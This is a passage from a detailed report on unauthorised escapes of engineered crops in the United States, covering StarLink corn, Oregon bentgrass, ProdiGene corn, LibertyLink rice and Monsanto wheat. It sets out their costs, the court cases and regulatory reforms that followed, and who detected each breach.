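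The same method did detect antibodies in people with known allergies to cats, grass or peanuts, so it worked in general. But the laboratory had no blood from anyone known to be allergic to Cry9C, and CDC acknowledged that food allergies can occur without detectable IgE. Environmental Defense, a campaign group, objected that the study had examined a few people who came forward rather than those most at risk, such as young children and workers in the food industry. The sample was also so small that, even if Cry9C had caused one in ten such reactions, there was a 17 per cent chance that none of the 17 people was among those cases. The investigation found no evidence of harm, but it could not rule out a rare allergy.

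In November 2000, EPA's advisers judged that Cry9C had a medium likelihood of being an allergen, but that people were eating so little of it that the risk to the public was low. In July 2001 they said they could not identify a safe level, and EPA refused to allow any in food.

Grain testing therefore went on long after the last of StarLink's three growing seasons. FDA (2001) issued final guidance in January of that year, advising dry mills to test incoming yellow corn and send any positive lots to feed or industrial use. More than seven years later, EPA (2008) announced that further testing would add no protection, and FDA withdrew its guidance the same day. By then, mills and elevators had run over four million tests for StarLink.

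### What it cost corn growers

GAO's 2008 review cites one estimate that StarLink cost US corn producers $26 million to $288 million in revenue in the 2000/2001 marketing year, and another that it lowered the price of corn by 6.8 per cent for a year.

Schmitz and colleagues based the revenue estimate on the cost of keeping StarLink out of food and out of exports to Japan. They assumed that testing and separate handling added 10 to 19.75 cents a bushel, and that buyers passed part of this cost back to farmers by paying less. A model of supply and demand gave a price drop of about 3 to 10 cents a bushel, or $298 million to $964 million in all. However, corn was already cheap that year, and the government paid farmers the difference when the price fell below a set rate. Subtracting the losses these payments covered left $26 million to $288 million.

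Carter and Smith estimated the fall in corn prices by comparing corn with sorghum, a similar feed grain that had no engineered varieties. The ratio of their prices had been stable for a decade. In July 2000, the price of corn dropped by about 15 per cent relative to sorghum within two weeks. They forecast what each price would have been without this shift and compared the forecasts with actual prices, which gave a 6.8 per cent fall for corn. The rest of the change came from a rise in the price of sorghum. They reported the same figure for corn in the published version, *Estimating the Market Effect of a Food Scare* (2007).

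The timing weakens this estimate, because the break came two months before the taco shell story. Carter and Smith argue that traders already suspected contamination, and note that corn sales to Japan also dropped sharply that July. This is plausible, but the price data alone cannot show what traders knew. Han and Garcia, in *GMO Contamination Price Effects in the U.S. Corn Market*, also found a large StarLink effect, though they used the same method of comparing substitutes.

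The two estimates are closer than they look. US farmers received about $15.2 billion for corn in 2000, and 6.8 per cent of that is roughly $1 billion, near the top of the range that Schmitz and colleagues calculated before counting government payments. Taxpayers probably bore much of the loss. Neither estimate includes the cost of the food recalls or the Aventis buyback. Consumers who said StarLink had made them ill settled a lawsuit for $9 million in 2002, despite the negative blood tests, and growers of other corn settled theirs for $110 million in 2003.

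### Faulty design or poor compliance

There is good evidence that compliance was poor. Growers said nobody had warned them, the company's own survey found that grain had reached people who should not have had it, and EPA let planting continue after receiving the survey. If every farmer had known and followed the rules, much less StarLink would have reached food.

This probably would not have been enough. The 2000 crop came to about 52.5 million bushels. If 99 per cent of it had gone to permitted uses and the other 525,000 bushels had entered the food supply, diluted to one kernel in 500, they could have made more than 260 million bushels fail a 2,400-kernel test. That is about a quarter of the corn Americans use for food in a year. Real mixing is less even, but the calculation shows that the restriction left little room for error.

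Many observers questioned the split approval because the US grain market had no established way to keep particular lots of corn apart, according to the Pew Charitable Trusts, a US policy organisation. Traders do separate some speciality grain, such as high-oil corn. But Schmitz and colleagues point out that buyers of high-oil corn accept some mixing, whereas a single StarLink kernel in a sample could lead buyers to reject a shipment.

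The restriction therefore failed mainly because of its design. EPA required near-perfect separation from a system built to mix grain, and it extended the rules to neighbours and elevators that had no contract with the company and might not have known the crop was there. Poor compliance made the breach larger and probably earlier.

### Two reforms

EPA stopped granting split approvals, which allowed an engineered crop such as corn to be used for feed but not food. A developer now has to settle the food safety question before selling any seed, so a crop that is useful as feed may stay off the market while that question remains open. But grain that reaches the wrong buyer will already have passed a food safety review.

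EPA also began requiring developers to supply a quick method for detecting their product. StarLink had been on sale for more than two years when the taco shell story broke, but USDA did not validate test kits for elevators and mills until that December. Bucchini and Goldman had called for such a requirement, arguing that regulators need valid tests to enforce limits and monitor products after sale. USDA did not require the same for field trials. In 2008 GAO found that the department still relied on developers to volunteer test methods when it suspected that a trial crop had escaped.

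## Creeping bentgrass in Oregon, from 2003: pollen and seed beyond the isolation distance

Creeping bentgrass is a dense, low-growing grass used on golf greens. In 2002 the lawn-care company Scotts planted about 420 acres of an engineered version in central Oregon. This grass was still in trials, unlike StarLink, which had escaped its restrictions after it went on sale. In 2003 its pollen fertilised plants up to 21 kilometres away, and storms blew seed out of the harvested fields. Researchers were still finding engineered plants in the area in 2016.

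### Why the grass is hard to confine

Unlike corn, creeping bentgrass is a perennial, so one escaped plant can flower and set seed for several years. It also spreads by stolons, runners that root along the ground. Wind, water and animals carry its tiny seeds.

The plants mostly fertilise one another with pollen carried by the wind. Only about 1 per cent of the pollen is still viable after two hours, but in that time a breeze of 10 kilometres an hour can carry it 20 kilometres.

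Creeping bentgrass grows wild throughout the United States. Near the Oregon fields, it shared ditches and canal banks with redtop, a close relative with which it can cross. Their hybrids can be so hard to identify by eye that Zapiola and Mallory-Smith (2017), in *Pollen-mediated gene flow from transgenic perennial creeping bentgrass*, used DNA tests to classify some plants. A crew clearing an isolation zone could easily miss these hybrids.

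### The engineered line and its control district

Scotts and Monsanto, a seed and chemical company, developed the grass to survive glyphosate, the weedkiller sold as Roundup. Glyphosate blocks an enzyme that plants need to make three amino acids. The companies added a bacterial gene for a version of the enzyme that keeps working after spraying, so a greenkeeper could spray a whole putting green and kill only the weeds. APHIS's *Preliminary Plant Pest Risk Assessment* (2015) reports that the companies chose this line, ASR368, from more than 400 candidates and ran more than 90 experiments on it at 65 locations between 1999 and 2003.

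Oregon's agriculture department set up a control district of about 11,000 acres near Madras for the trial, with rules on how growers produced seed and how far apart they kept their fields. According to *International Center for Technology Assessment v. Johanns* (2007), a U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruling in a lawsuit over the trials, APHIS allowed up to 600 acres under a notification. Scotts planted 421 acres, about 170 times the usual one-hectare size of a confined trial.

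Scotts also grew the grass in Canyon County, Idaho, near the Oregon border. Two fields there, covering 83 acres, produced seed. The company destroyed a third field of 40 acres before it produced seed.

### How far the pollen travelled

EPA scientists measured gene flow during the 2003 flowering season. Watrud, Lee and colleagues (2004), in *Evidence for landscape-level, pollen-mediated gene flow from genetically modified creeping bentgrass*, tested seed from 138 "sentinel" plants, ordinary creeping bentgrass that the team had placed at various distances from the fields. They also tested seed from 69 "resident" bentgrass plants that already grew in the area.

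The team raised seedlings in a greenhouse and sprayed them with glyphosate. They checked the survivors for the engineered protein, then for the gene. Engineered seedlings came from 75 of the sentinel plants (54 per cent) and 29 of the resident plants (42 per cent).

These figures count any plant with at least one engineered seedling, so they overstate how common the gene was. Only about 0.03 per cent of seeds from resident creeping bentgrass and 0.04 per cent of those from resident redtop carried it. The rate was much higher in the sentinel plants, probably because the resident grasses flowered two to three weeks later than the trial fields and missed much of the pollen.

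Most of the sentinel plants that received the gene were downwind, within about 1.3 miles (2 kilometres) of the district's edge, according to APHIS's *Final Environmental Impact Statement* (2016). The farthest was 13 miles (21 kilometres) away, roughly 100 times the isolation distance for trial corn. Times Higher Education (2004) reported that this was thought to be a record distance for pollen from any engineered plant.

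The gene's frequency generally fell with distance, though unevenly. The researchers' map showed a patch of about two square miles in Madras where 0.2 to 0.3 per cent of seeds carried the gene, surrounded by rings of lower values. Closer to the fields, Zapiola and Mallory-Smith found the gene in 2.7 per cent of seedlings from ordinary creeping bentgrass in the same year, about 90 times the rate among resident plants outside the district. The 2.7 per cent figure is imprecise because the seed came from only four plants.

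### Storms, seed and established plants

An engineered seedling in a greenhouse proves that pollen arrived, but not that the grass can establish itself outdoors. Surveys over the next three years settled whether it could.

In mid-August 2003, two windstorms struck the Madras site while the cut grass lay in rows. They scattered seed to the south and east, some of it beyond the control district. Jay Reichman and colleagues, including several of the EPA team, later searched for established plants. In 2006 they reported finding nine engineered ones outside the district, according to The Nature Institute, a US research organisation. Some were in the Crooked River National Grassland, which is public land.

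María Luz Zapiola and colleagues at Oregon State University surveyed 610 kilometres of canals, ditches, roadsides and pipelines between 2003 and 2006. They found no engineered plants outside the fields in the first year, but in 2006, 62 per cent of the creeping bentgrass plants they tested were engineered. By 2008 they had concluded that complete removal was probably not feasible.

Zapiola and Mallory-Smith also collected seed from ordinary plants during the survey, to see how much new gene flow came from pollen.

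| Year | Engineered seedlings from ordinary creeping bentgrass | Engineered seedlings from ordinary redtop |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 29 of 1,063 (2.7%) | 29 of 14,351 (0.2%) |
| 2004 | 9 of 719 (1.3%) | 51 of 138,960 (0.04%) |
| 2005 | 16 of 6,394 (0.3%) | 0 of 21,585 |
| 2006 | 0 of 3,494 | 2 of 51,277 (0.004%) |

The team sampled different places each year, so the table does not give a precise trend. One would still expect a fall after 2003, because the trial fields no longer produced pollen and Scotts was removing escaped plants.

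Seed can explain why most of the plants tested in 2006 were engineered, whereas rates this low cannot. Between 90 and 99 per cent of the seedlings grown from escaped engineered plants carried the gene, so each surviving plant could start a new patch. Farmers and irrigation staff also sprayed glyphosate along the waterways, which killed ordinary bentgrass and left the engineered plants with less competition. Without glyphosate, the gene gives the grass no known advantage but does not seem to weaken it.

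### Whether a wider gap would have worked

An isolation distance is based largely on how far pollen usually travels, and most of the gene flow in Oregon was fairly local. But the rate at which gene flow declines with distance near a field does not necessarily hold farther away.

Watrud and colleagues found engineered seedlings 21 kilometres from the field. If 3 per cent of seeds carried the gene at the field's edge and the share fell tenfold with every kilometre, only about 3 in 10²³ would carry it at that distance, and nobody would find one. The decline must therefore be much slower at long range. Small trials rarely reveal this because they release too little pollen for such rare crosses to show up. If each hectare sheds the same amount, a 170-hectare planting makes any given long-distance cross about 170 times as likely as a one-hectare plot does.

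The pollen results therefore support the view that a boundary based on typical spread will eventually fail, but they explain less about the plants that became established. APHIS concluded that those near Madras came mainly from seed scattered by the storms. A wider gap between flowering fields would have done little to stop wind from scattering seed left to dry in the open.

The storms may not have been especially rare either. APHIS called them an "unforeseen wind event", but Zapiola and Mallory-Smith describe strong winds as characteristic of the area. If they are right, Scotts and the regulators overlooked an ordinary local hazard.

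### The 2007 ruling and penalty

Environmental groups and several individuals had sued USDA in 2003. To bring the case, they had to show a real risk to places they used. Scotts replied that the chance of the grass affecting their enjoyment of those places was less than five in ten million. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia reworked the estimate with formulas from Scotts's own expert. For the part of Madras with the most engineered seed, the calculation ran as follows:

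1. If 0.3 per cent of seeds carry the gene and an acre holds four bentgrass plants, the chance that at least one is engineered is 1 − 0.997⁴, or about 1.2 per cent.
2. A single copy of a gene has a chance of 1/(2N) of persisting among N plants. With four plants that is one in eight, which reduces the risk to about 0.15 per cent per acre.
3. Across 60 to 70 acres of suitable ground, the upper estimate is 8.9 to 10.4 per cent.

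The expert had set N at 40 in the second step, although he was calculating the risk for an acre with four plants. That choice alone made his estimate of the risk ten times smaller. The court's own figure was rough and left out the advantage Roundup spraying would give the grass. By then, Reichman and colleagues had found engineered plants in one of the places in dispute.

In February 2007 the court ruled that USDA had broken environmental law. APHIS had treated the trials as exempt from environmental review, as it did with confined field trials in general. Its own rules made an exception for trials that might significantly affect the environment, but the court found no evidence that the agency had considered whether these trials might do so. The judge also noted that APHIS had originally justified the exemption by referring to "small-scale" tests. The ruling barred the agency from processing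 further permits or notifications without first considering whether the exception applied.

The government won on another point. APHIS had relied on state officials to tell it whether the grass was a weed locally, even though they did not have to reply. The judge found this troubling but accepted it as a permissible reading of the rules. An appeal against the ruling failed, according to *DC Circuit Court says no to Scotts and Monsanto on biotech grasses*, by the Center for Food Safety, one of the groups that had sued.

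USDA (2007) announced in November that Scotts would pay $500,000, the maximum civil penalty under the Plant Protection Act. The settlement resolved allegations that the company had broken trial conditions and moved engineered seed improperly. USDA also alleged that Scotts had not run the 2003 Oregon trial so as to keep the grass and its offspring from persisting. Scotts had earlier been accused of not telling APHIS about that year's accidental release. Since 2004, APHIS had required the company to find and remove escaped plants.

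Scotts also agreed to hold three public workshops for other developers on preventing and handling such incidents. The case covered trials in Oregon and 20 other states, according to Doering's *Scotts to pay $500,000 fine over biotech bentgrass*.

### A second escape, found by a resident

The Idaho grass went unnoticed in eastern Oregon for longer. In 2010 a resident of Malheur County, just across the border from Canyon County, found grass that Roundup would not kill and sent a sample to Carol Mallory-Smith at Oregon State University. Testing showed that it was the engineered bentgrass. Lies (2010) reported in *GM bentgrass found in Eastern Oregon* that the grass was growing along several miles of irrigation canals and field borders.

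Scotts had held no trials in Malheur County. APHIS suspected the Idaho fields but never established how the grass escaped from them. The company had destroyed the last plants at those sites in 2006, so the escape went undetected for at least four years. Near Madras, where scientists were already studying the trial, it had taken about a year to identify plants outside the district.

In 2011 Scotts promised to work "as long as it takes" to eradicate the grass, according to GMWatch's *Scotts unveils eradication plan for GMO bentgrass*. Contractors sprayed it with other herbicides and burned seed heads where they could not spray in time. Surveying in spring 2015, the company found 478 plants in Malheur County, 116 in Jefferson County (which includes Madras) and 30 in Canyon County.

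A year later, Scotts counted 424 in Malheur and 441 in Jefferson, according to Blue Mountain Eagle's *Where uncertainty grows*. The Jefferson total had almost quadrupled. The increase could reflect new growth or a more thorough search, but either way the low 2015 count did not mean the grass was nearly gone.

### Deregulation and the cost of control

Scotts and Monsanto asked APHIS in 2015 to stop regulating the grass and promised never to sell or license it. Scotts had already destroyed its commercial seed stock. APHIS agreed in January 2017, as Genetic Literacy Project's *USDA will not regulate Scotts’ and Monsanto’s glyphosate-resistant GMO grass* (2017) reported. The agency had concluded that the grass was unlikely to be a plant pest, which put it outside part 340.

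In 2015, Scotts signed a ten-year agreement with USDA to help control the escaped grass. After the third year, its role was due to shrink to monitoring, education and technical advice. APHIS expected landowners to continue controlling the grass as part of normal canal maintenance. Katy Coba, then Oregon's agriculture director, objected that the plan "passes the burden for management" to the people affected, according to GMWatch's *Farmers challenge USDA's GMO bentgrass plan*.

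Newsweek's *Getting Bent Over Bentgrass* (2017) reported that Scotts had spent millions of dollars without eradicating the grass. The agreement's ten-year term ended in about 2025. Unless the parties extended it, landowners and irrigation districts now have to deal with any remaining plants themselves.

### Whether the escape did any harm

APHIS argued that the engineered grass behaves like ordinary creeping bentgrass, which already grows in every state. In 2014 its specialists rated the two as equally likely to become weeds. The agency also listed ways to remove the engineered plants, including several other herbicides, mowing, burning and pulling by hand. The companies likewise maintained that the grass posed no plant pest risk. GAO noted in 2008 that federal agencies knew of no environmental damage from any unauthorised release of an engineered crop.

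Canal managers had a more practical complaint. High Country News' *Genetically modified grass creeps across eastern Oregon* reported in 2018 that the grass had not caused the catastrophe some campaigners predicted, but that it collected sediment, slowed the water and was hard to control. Glyphosate had been a routine way to clear these waterways, and the alternatives were not always readily available. In 2011, Scotts's contractors depended on two herbicides that Oregon had allowed under emergency permits.

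Critics also objected to engineered grass spreading among native plants on public land. In court, USDA and Scotts argued that visitors could tell it from ordinary bentgrass only by spraying it with Roundup. The judge replied that a threat to native plants could harm people who valued them, whether or not they could tell the grasses apart.

The evidence of extra work and expense is strong. Nobody has shown wider ecological damage, although that question received less study. Watrud and colleagues called for research into how the gene might affect plant communities, but the later Oregon surveys mainly measured where it had spread.

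## ProdiGene corn, LibertyLink rice and Oregon wheat: plants and seed left after trials ended

The Oregon bentgrass escaped while Scotts was still growing it. Trial plants can also escape after harvest, when fewer people are watching the field. In 2002, drug-producing corn from the previous year's trials came up among soybeans in Iowa and Nebraska. In 2006, a rice buyer detected an engineered line that its developer had last tested in 2001. In 2013, an Oregon farmer found engineered wheat about 12 years after the last trials in the state. USDA could trace the corn to particular fields, but it never established how the rice or the Oregon wheat had escaped.

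### ProdiGene corn, 2002

ProdiGene, a biotechnology company in College Station, Texas, engineered corn to make a protein for a pig vaccine. It ran trials in 2001, and the following year farmers planted soybeans on two of the plots. Kernels left from the trials sprouted among the soybeans.

Inspectors visited the Iowa site in September 2002. BioCentury's *More pharming violations reported* (2002) says they found volunteer corn plants with tassels in the soybean field, and more in a pile of corn plants that workers had pulled up earlier in the season. Workers had therefore missed some plants and failed to dispose of others properly. ProdiGene had not reported the tasselled plants within 24 hours, as its permit required. Because their pollen might have reached ordinary corn nearby, USDA ordered the company to destroy 155 acres of it.

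At the other site, inspectors again found tasselled corn among the soybeans and told ProdiGene to remove it before the harvest. According to APHIS's *Noncompliance History*, the harvest went ahead with corn plants still standing in the field. The soybeans went to a grain elevator in Nebraska, where they were mixed with 500,000 bushels of other soybeans. USDA stopped the whole lot from leaving the elevator and destroyed it.

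None of the corn reached food or animal feed, and FDA said the small amount in the soybeans would have posed no risk to health. Dwain Ford, president of the American Soybean Association, said in the association's *NCGA, ASA, AFBF concerned about compliance infractions* that the case "clearly displays the regulatory process is working". He was partly right, since the inspectors found the volunteers in time, but they relied on the company to remove them, and nobody made sure the harvest was delayed until it had. A few corn plants then led to the loss of an entire elevator's stock because, as with StarLink, the grain system had already mixed one field's crop with many others.

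That December, USDA (2002) announced that ProdiGene had agreed to pay a $250,000 penalty without admitting or denying a violation. The company also had to repay the cost of buying and destroying the soybeans and cleaning the elevator. Just Food's *USA ProdiGene fined over contamination incident* valued the soybeans at $2.7 million. The Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI), a consumer group, put the whole bill at about $3 million. In *USDA gives biotech violator kid gloves treatment*, CSPI objected that the company did not have to start paying until 2004 and would owe no interest. The settlement also required a $1 million trust fund for future clean-ups, a new compliance programme and outside audits.

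USDA published its stricter conditions for drug and industrial crops in March 2003, a few months after the settlement. It planned to inspect each trial up to five times during the growing season and twice more afterwards, to look for volunteers. The limits on growing food crops at the site the following year addressed the cause of the Nebraska case most directly, because a missed volunteer is much less likely to reach a grain elevator if nobody harvests a food crop from the plot.

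ProdiGene's violations continued under the new rules. After a 2004 trial, an inspector found volunteer corn flowering in the fallow zone and in a sorghum field within the one-mile isolation distance. Workers had also cut oats from the border rows and baled them as feed for animals on the farm. ProdiGene destroyed the volunteers and ploughed under the sorghum, and USDA had the suspect bales quarantined and destroyed. In 2007 the company paid another penalty and promised that neither it nor any successor would apply to run a trial again.

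Other developers left material behind. APHIS lists a case in which Monsanto failed to check a former trial plot for volunteers, which then shed pollen in commercial corn planted over the site. Field workers had warned the company, but it did not act promptly or tell the agency. Monsanto paid $12,500, one-twentieth of ProdiGene's first penalty. Ventria Bioscience had used a storage bin for drug-producing rice and sold it in 2010, before APHIS could certify that it was clean. The agency tracked down the bin and found no rice in it, but Ventria still paid a penalty.

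### LibertyLink rice, 2006

LibertyLink rice 601 tolerates glufosinate, a weedkiller sold as Liberty. Aventis CropScience, the company behind StarLink, began testing the rice in Puerto Rico in December 1998 and later ran trials in Louisiana, Mississippi, Arkansas and Texas. The last trial was in 2001, around the time Bayer bought Aventis CropScience.

Neither company asked USDA to approve the line for sale. The department had already approved two nearly identical lines, but they never went on sale either. Endres and Gardner explain in *Genetically Engineered Rice* (2006) that growers did not want rice that Japan and the European Union had not yet accepted. The developer seemed to have avoided a trade dispute by leaving all three lines off the market.

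In January 2006, an export customer of Riceland Foods, the largest US rice cooperative, detected engineered material in the cooperative's rice. Cowan's *Agricultural Biotechnology* (2011) reports that Riceland sent a sample to a laboratory, which identified a Bayer trait also present in approved corn, soybeans, canola and cotton. Riceland assumed that fragments of corn or soybean had got into the rice during transport. In May it sampled several storage sites and found the trait scattered across the rice-growing region. It told Bayer in early June, and Bayer's tests found the trait in about six of every 10,000 kernels.

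USDA did not hear of the contamination until 31 July, at least six months after the customer found it. It announced the contamination on 18 August, after reviewing the rice's safety and approving a test for the line. Campaigners criticised the department for taking almost three weeks, but Endres and Gardner thought the wait was useful because USDA could reassure buyers and give them a test at the same time. Their argument does not apply to the longer delay before Bayer and Riceland's findings reached the department.

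Farmers had not noticed the engineered rice because it looked like any other, and they had no reason to spray ordinary rice with glufosinate, which would have damaged it. The contamination was also sparse. At a rate of six engineered kernels in 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 kernels has a 55 per cent chance of containing none.

### The search for the source

Investigators traced 601 to one variety, Cheniere, a long-grain rice developed by Louisiana State University. The university tested its foundation seed, the pure stock from which seed growers produce the much larger amounts that farmers plant. It found 601 in a sample from 2003 but not in one from 2005, the news site SeedQuest reported. The gene had therefore entered the variety by 2003. A contaminated batch of foundation seed could also explain why Riceland found the trait in so many places, since the seed's descendants would have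 gone to farms throughout the region.

USDA spent more than 8,500 staff hours on the case and visited over 45 locations in 11 states and Puerto Rico. It tested 396 samples from 57 rice varieties. USDA (2007) reported that the university's research station in Crowley, Louisiana, had grown 601 under contract from 1999 to 2001, at the same time as Cheniere, but it could not establish how the gene passed from 601 to Cheniere.

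The South Korean agricultural research institute KREI reports in its summary of the investigation that the two crops grew 210 feet (64 metres) apart in 1999, 3,000 feet (914 metres) in 2000 and 165 feet (50 metres) in 2001. The breeders had kept no representative Cheniere seed from the years that mattered most, 1999 to 2002.

Those samples could have narrowed the search considerably. If the seed harvested in 2000 had tested negative and the seed from 2001 positive, investigators could have concentrated on the one season in which the crops stood 165 feet apart. If the first positive sample had come from 2002, after the last trial, pollen from a trial plot would have been an unlikely cause, and a volunteer plant or a mistake in handling seed would have been more plausible.

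Without the samples, several explanations remained possible. Endres and Gardner considered pollen drift between fields unlikely, because rice normally fertilises itself. They suggested that a volunteer might have crossed with new rice in the same field, that birds or floodwater might have moved grain, or that workers might have accidentally mixed seed. According to KREI's summary, the station never planted Cheniere where 601 had grown, which makes the volunteer theory less likely. Steve Linscombe, the station's director, said it had kept the trial plots farther from other rice than the rules required. That distance would have made pollen less likely to reach Cheniere but would not have prevented a mix-up in a seed store.

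The investigation had meanwhile uncovered a second escape. Arkansas began testing seed because of 601, and in December 2006 its State Plant Board reported engineered material in Clearfield 131, a variety sold by the chemical company BASF. More than 30 per cent of the samples were positive. The source was another Bayer line, LibertyLink rice 604, which might have gone unnoticed for longer without the search for 601. In March 2007, USDA stopped the distribution and planting of Clearfield 131.

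The Crowley station had grown both 604 and Clearfield 131, but not at the same time, so direct cross-pollination was probably not the cause. At a 2008 congressional hearing, published as the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *Is USDA Accounting for Costs to Farmers Caused by Contamination* (2009), the chairman, Dennis Kucinich, said that APHIS had traced the 601 contamination to a Louisiana trial plot, but GAO noted that the investigators could not show conclusively that seed had mixed or crossed at the station. Crowley is the most likely source because it had handled both engineered lines and both contaminated varieties, but this does not show how the contamination happened.

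USDA took no enforcement action against Bayer or the station, citing a lack of evidence. The USA Rice Federation (2007), a trade group, complained that the investigation had produced few answers. By then the department had deregulated 601 because it closely resembled the approved lines. Bayer said it did not intend to sell the rice.

### Lost exports and a $750 million settlement

Both engineered lines contain a protein that people had eaten in other approved crops for more than ten years. FDA said the traces in rice posed no health concern, but Japan still banned US long-grain rice, and the European Union required tests on US shipments and turned many away. According to GAO, this effectively ended a trade that had accounted for as much as 10 per cent of US long-grain exports.

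The price of rice for later delivery fell about 7 per cent in the week after the announcement, from $9.70 to $8.99 per hundred pounds. By 29 September it had recovered to almost $9.67. Endres and Gardner concluded that the damage was brief compared with StarLink's, and that a farmer who stored rice until the price recovered would have lost only the cost of storage. But they were writing in December 2006, and warned that lasting trade barriers could still reduce prices. The recovery in the overall price also does not show what farmers would have earned if the European market had been open.

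The main loss estimate, from Neal Blue's 2007 report for Greenpeace International, is much higher. It put the worldwide cost of both escapes at $741 million to $1.285 billion, including lost exports, seed testing, grain elevator cleaning and food recalls. Greenpeace opposes engineered crops, so it had an interest in a large figure. A lawyer for the farmers expected to claim about $1 billion, but also had an interest in the result.

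How the contamination reached a farm also affected what the farmer could claim in court. In the StarLink litigation, a judge had ruled that farmers could claim if pollen or stray grain had contaminated their crop. Farmers who had unknowingly bought contaminated seed could not use the same kind of claim to recover purely financial losses, because they could have asked the seller for a guarantee. Endres and Gardner warned that this rule might exclude some rice growers, since Cheniere seed contained 601. Bayer also argued early on that farmers were partly to blame.

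The farmers had won six jury trials by the time of the settlement, according to Claims Journal's *Bayer Pays $750 Million to Settle Rice Contamination Cases* (2011). Bayer CropScience (2011) agreed to pay up to $750 million to anyone who had grown US long-grain rice between 2006 and 2010. About 11,000 farmers had sued, and the company continued to deny negligence, according to DW's *GM rice settlement* (2011). The sum is almost seven times what growers received over StarLink. Because it was negotiated, it does not measure the harm precisely, but it suggests that Bayer considered the farmers' claims a serious financial risk.

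Compensation came too late to affect some growers' plans. Harvey Howington, who had farmed 1,200 acres in Arkansas, including 500 of rice, told the organisers of the 2008 hearing that he gave up farming after the contamination and rented his land to neighbours.

### Slow reforms to records and samples

USDA published a list of lessons with its findings in October 2007. It was considering rules on how long developers must keep records, and wider gaps between engineered trials and fields where breeders produce seed. It also promoted a voluntary programme to help companies and universities improve their quality controls. In the 2008 Farm Bill, Congress told the department to consider further changes based on these lessons, including better records and access to representative samples.

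A test for the inserted DNA can identify an engineered line, but only if someone has developed the test and can supply a reference sample for comparison. USDA depended on developers to volunteer these samples, as it did for test methods, although GAO noted in 2008 that developers had cooperated so far. Endres and Gardner proposed that developers submit a test for every line before planting a trial, and also proposed regular checks of foundation seed.

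Binding changes took much longer. USDA proposed new regulations in October 2008 but withdrew them in February 2015, partly because their scope was unclear, according to GAO. The SECURE rule of 2020 set retention periods, including two years for records of permitted shipments, according to a law firm's summary, *USDA's New Rule Modernizing the Regulation of Biotechnology*. Those periods lost their legal force with the rest of SECURE in 2024, although APHIS can still make record-keeping a condition of individual permits.

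USDA also changed how it responds to traces of unapproved crops. Under a policy published in March 2007, it may decide that no clean-up is needed if the plant would qualify for notification and resembles one it has already deregulated. This avoids destroying grain that regulators consider harmless. But the policy does not bind foreign governments, whose restrictions caused much of the harm in the rice case.

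### Unapproved wheat, 2013 to 2019

Monsanto developed wheat that tolerates glyphosate and tested it in 16 US states from 1998. Some growers wanted the wheat, but others feared losing export customers. In March 2004, Japanese consumer groups reportedly told officials in North Dakota that Japan would buy no US wheat products if the government approved it. Monsanto stopped seeking approval that May, according to Cowan, although the FDA cleared the wheat two months later. The trials ended in 2005, and no engineered wheat had reached American farmers.

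In spring 2013, a farmer in eastern Oregon sprayed a fallow field with glyphosate and noticed that some wheat plants survived. Carol Mallory-Smith's laboratory at Oregon State University tested samples and alerted USDA. USDA confirmed that the plants carried Monsanto's gene for glyphosate resistance and announced the discovery on 29 May. Monsanto had held its last Oregon trials of this wheat in 2001.

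Genetic tests also showed that the plants had a mixture of traits typical of a breeding programme, in which researchers cross many lines, rather than the traits of a single commercial variety. This supported a link to old research material but did not identify a particular trial or explain how seed had reached the farm. Monsanto suggested that someone might have planted the wheat deliberately, but nobody produced proof. Investigators interviewed nearly 300 people and found no sign that the wheat had entered commerce. They closed the case in September 2014 without finding the source.

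Japan suspended purchases of the type of wheat grown in the region, and South Korean mills also stopped buying. Both resumed within about two months, after tests of US wheat found no engineered grain. In November 2014, Monsanto agreed to pay roughly $2.4 million to settle farmers' claims, a small fraction of what Bayer paid over rice. The most obvious difference is that the wheat turned up in one field, while the rice had already spread through the seed supply and into exports.

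More engineered wheat appeared over the next few years. In July 2014, someone reported suspected engineered plants at Montana State University's research centre in Huntley, where Monsanto and university researchers had tested the wheat from 2000 to 2003. APHIS confirmed the finding and sent Monsanto and the university warning letters for failing to meet the standards for field trials. The plants differed genetically from those in Oregon, which suggested a separate escape.

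In 2016 a farmer in Washington state found 22 engineered wheat plants in an unplanted field, and USDA confirmed another find in the state in 2019. In Alberta, Canada, a few plants survived spraying beside an access road in 2017. The Canadian Food Inspection Agency matched them to a Monsanto line, but the nearest known trial site was about 300 kilometres away. When the agency announced the finding in June 2018, Japan and South Korea again suspended wheat imports for several weeks, this time from Canada.

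USDA began requiring permits for all wheat trials in January 2016. Until then, developers could test wheat under a notification, which did not set trial-specific conditions for volunteer plants and leftover seed. The change can reduce escapes from new trials, but it does not remove any seed left by earlier ones.

### How delay affected the investigations

| Case | Last relevant trial | Discovery | Result for the developer |
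|---|---|---|---|
| ProdiGene corn | 2001 | 2002 | $250,000 penalty and the cost of the clean-up |
| LibertyLink rice 601 | 2001 | 2006 | No enforcement action, but a settlement of up to $750 million |
| Montana wheat | 2003 | 2014 | Warning letter |
| Oregon wheat | 2001 | 2013 | No enforcement action, but a settlement of about $2.4 million |

The time between the last trial and the discovery is only a rough estimate of how long a breach went undetected, because the breach may have happened before or after the last trial. Rice 601 could have escaped as early as 1999 or as late as 2003, so its escape went undetected for about three to seven years. Nobody knows whether the Oregon wheat seed escaped from a trial before 2001 or was stored and escaped a decade later.

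Both delay and the lack of a known link to a trial made enforcement harder. In Montana, 11 years had passed, but the plants were growing at the research centre that had hosted the trial, so APHIS could hold someone responsible. In Oregon, about as much time had passed, but the farm had no known connection to a trial. Good records of where seed went could have helped far more in Oregon than in Montana.

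The type of trait also affected how people found the plants. Farmers routinely spray fallow land with glyphosate, so a wheat plant that survives stands out even years after a trial. In ordinary use, nothing visible distinguished the rice, and only a laboratory test could identify it. A drought-tolerant or disease-resistant plant might be just as hard to notice, so plants that survive common weedkillers are probably overrepresented among the known escapes.

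Keeping more seed for future investigations also increases the risk that some will escape. In 2006, Syngenta failed to contain or destroy 29 pounds (13 kilograms) of regulated corn seed that it no longer needed. Someone misidentified the seed, and some of it spilled during transport. Syngenta paid a $13,125 penalty in 2008, after USDA had deregulated the parent line. A developer can avoid much of this risk by keeping a small, labelled reference sample and destroying the rest. For many tests, the sample can be ground seed or extracted DNA, neither of which can grow.

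## Who detects breaches of crop trials, and how

By autumn 2008, US agencies knew of six cases in which an engineered crop had entered the food or feed supply, or crops meant for it, without permission. GAO recorded how each was detected. Third parties, such as a grain buyer or a campaign group, detected four through testing. USDA detected one during an inspection, and a developer detected the other through its own tests.

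| Year | Release | Cause | Detected by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | StarLink corn | Cross-pollination and mixing after harvest | Third-party testing |
| 2002 | ProdiGene corn | Cross-pollination and volunteers | USDA inspection |
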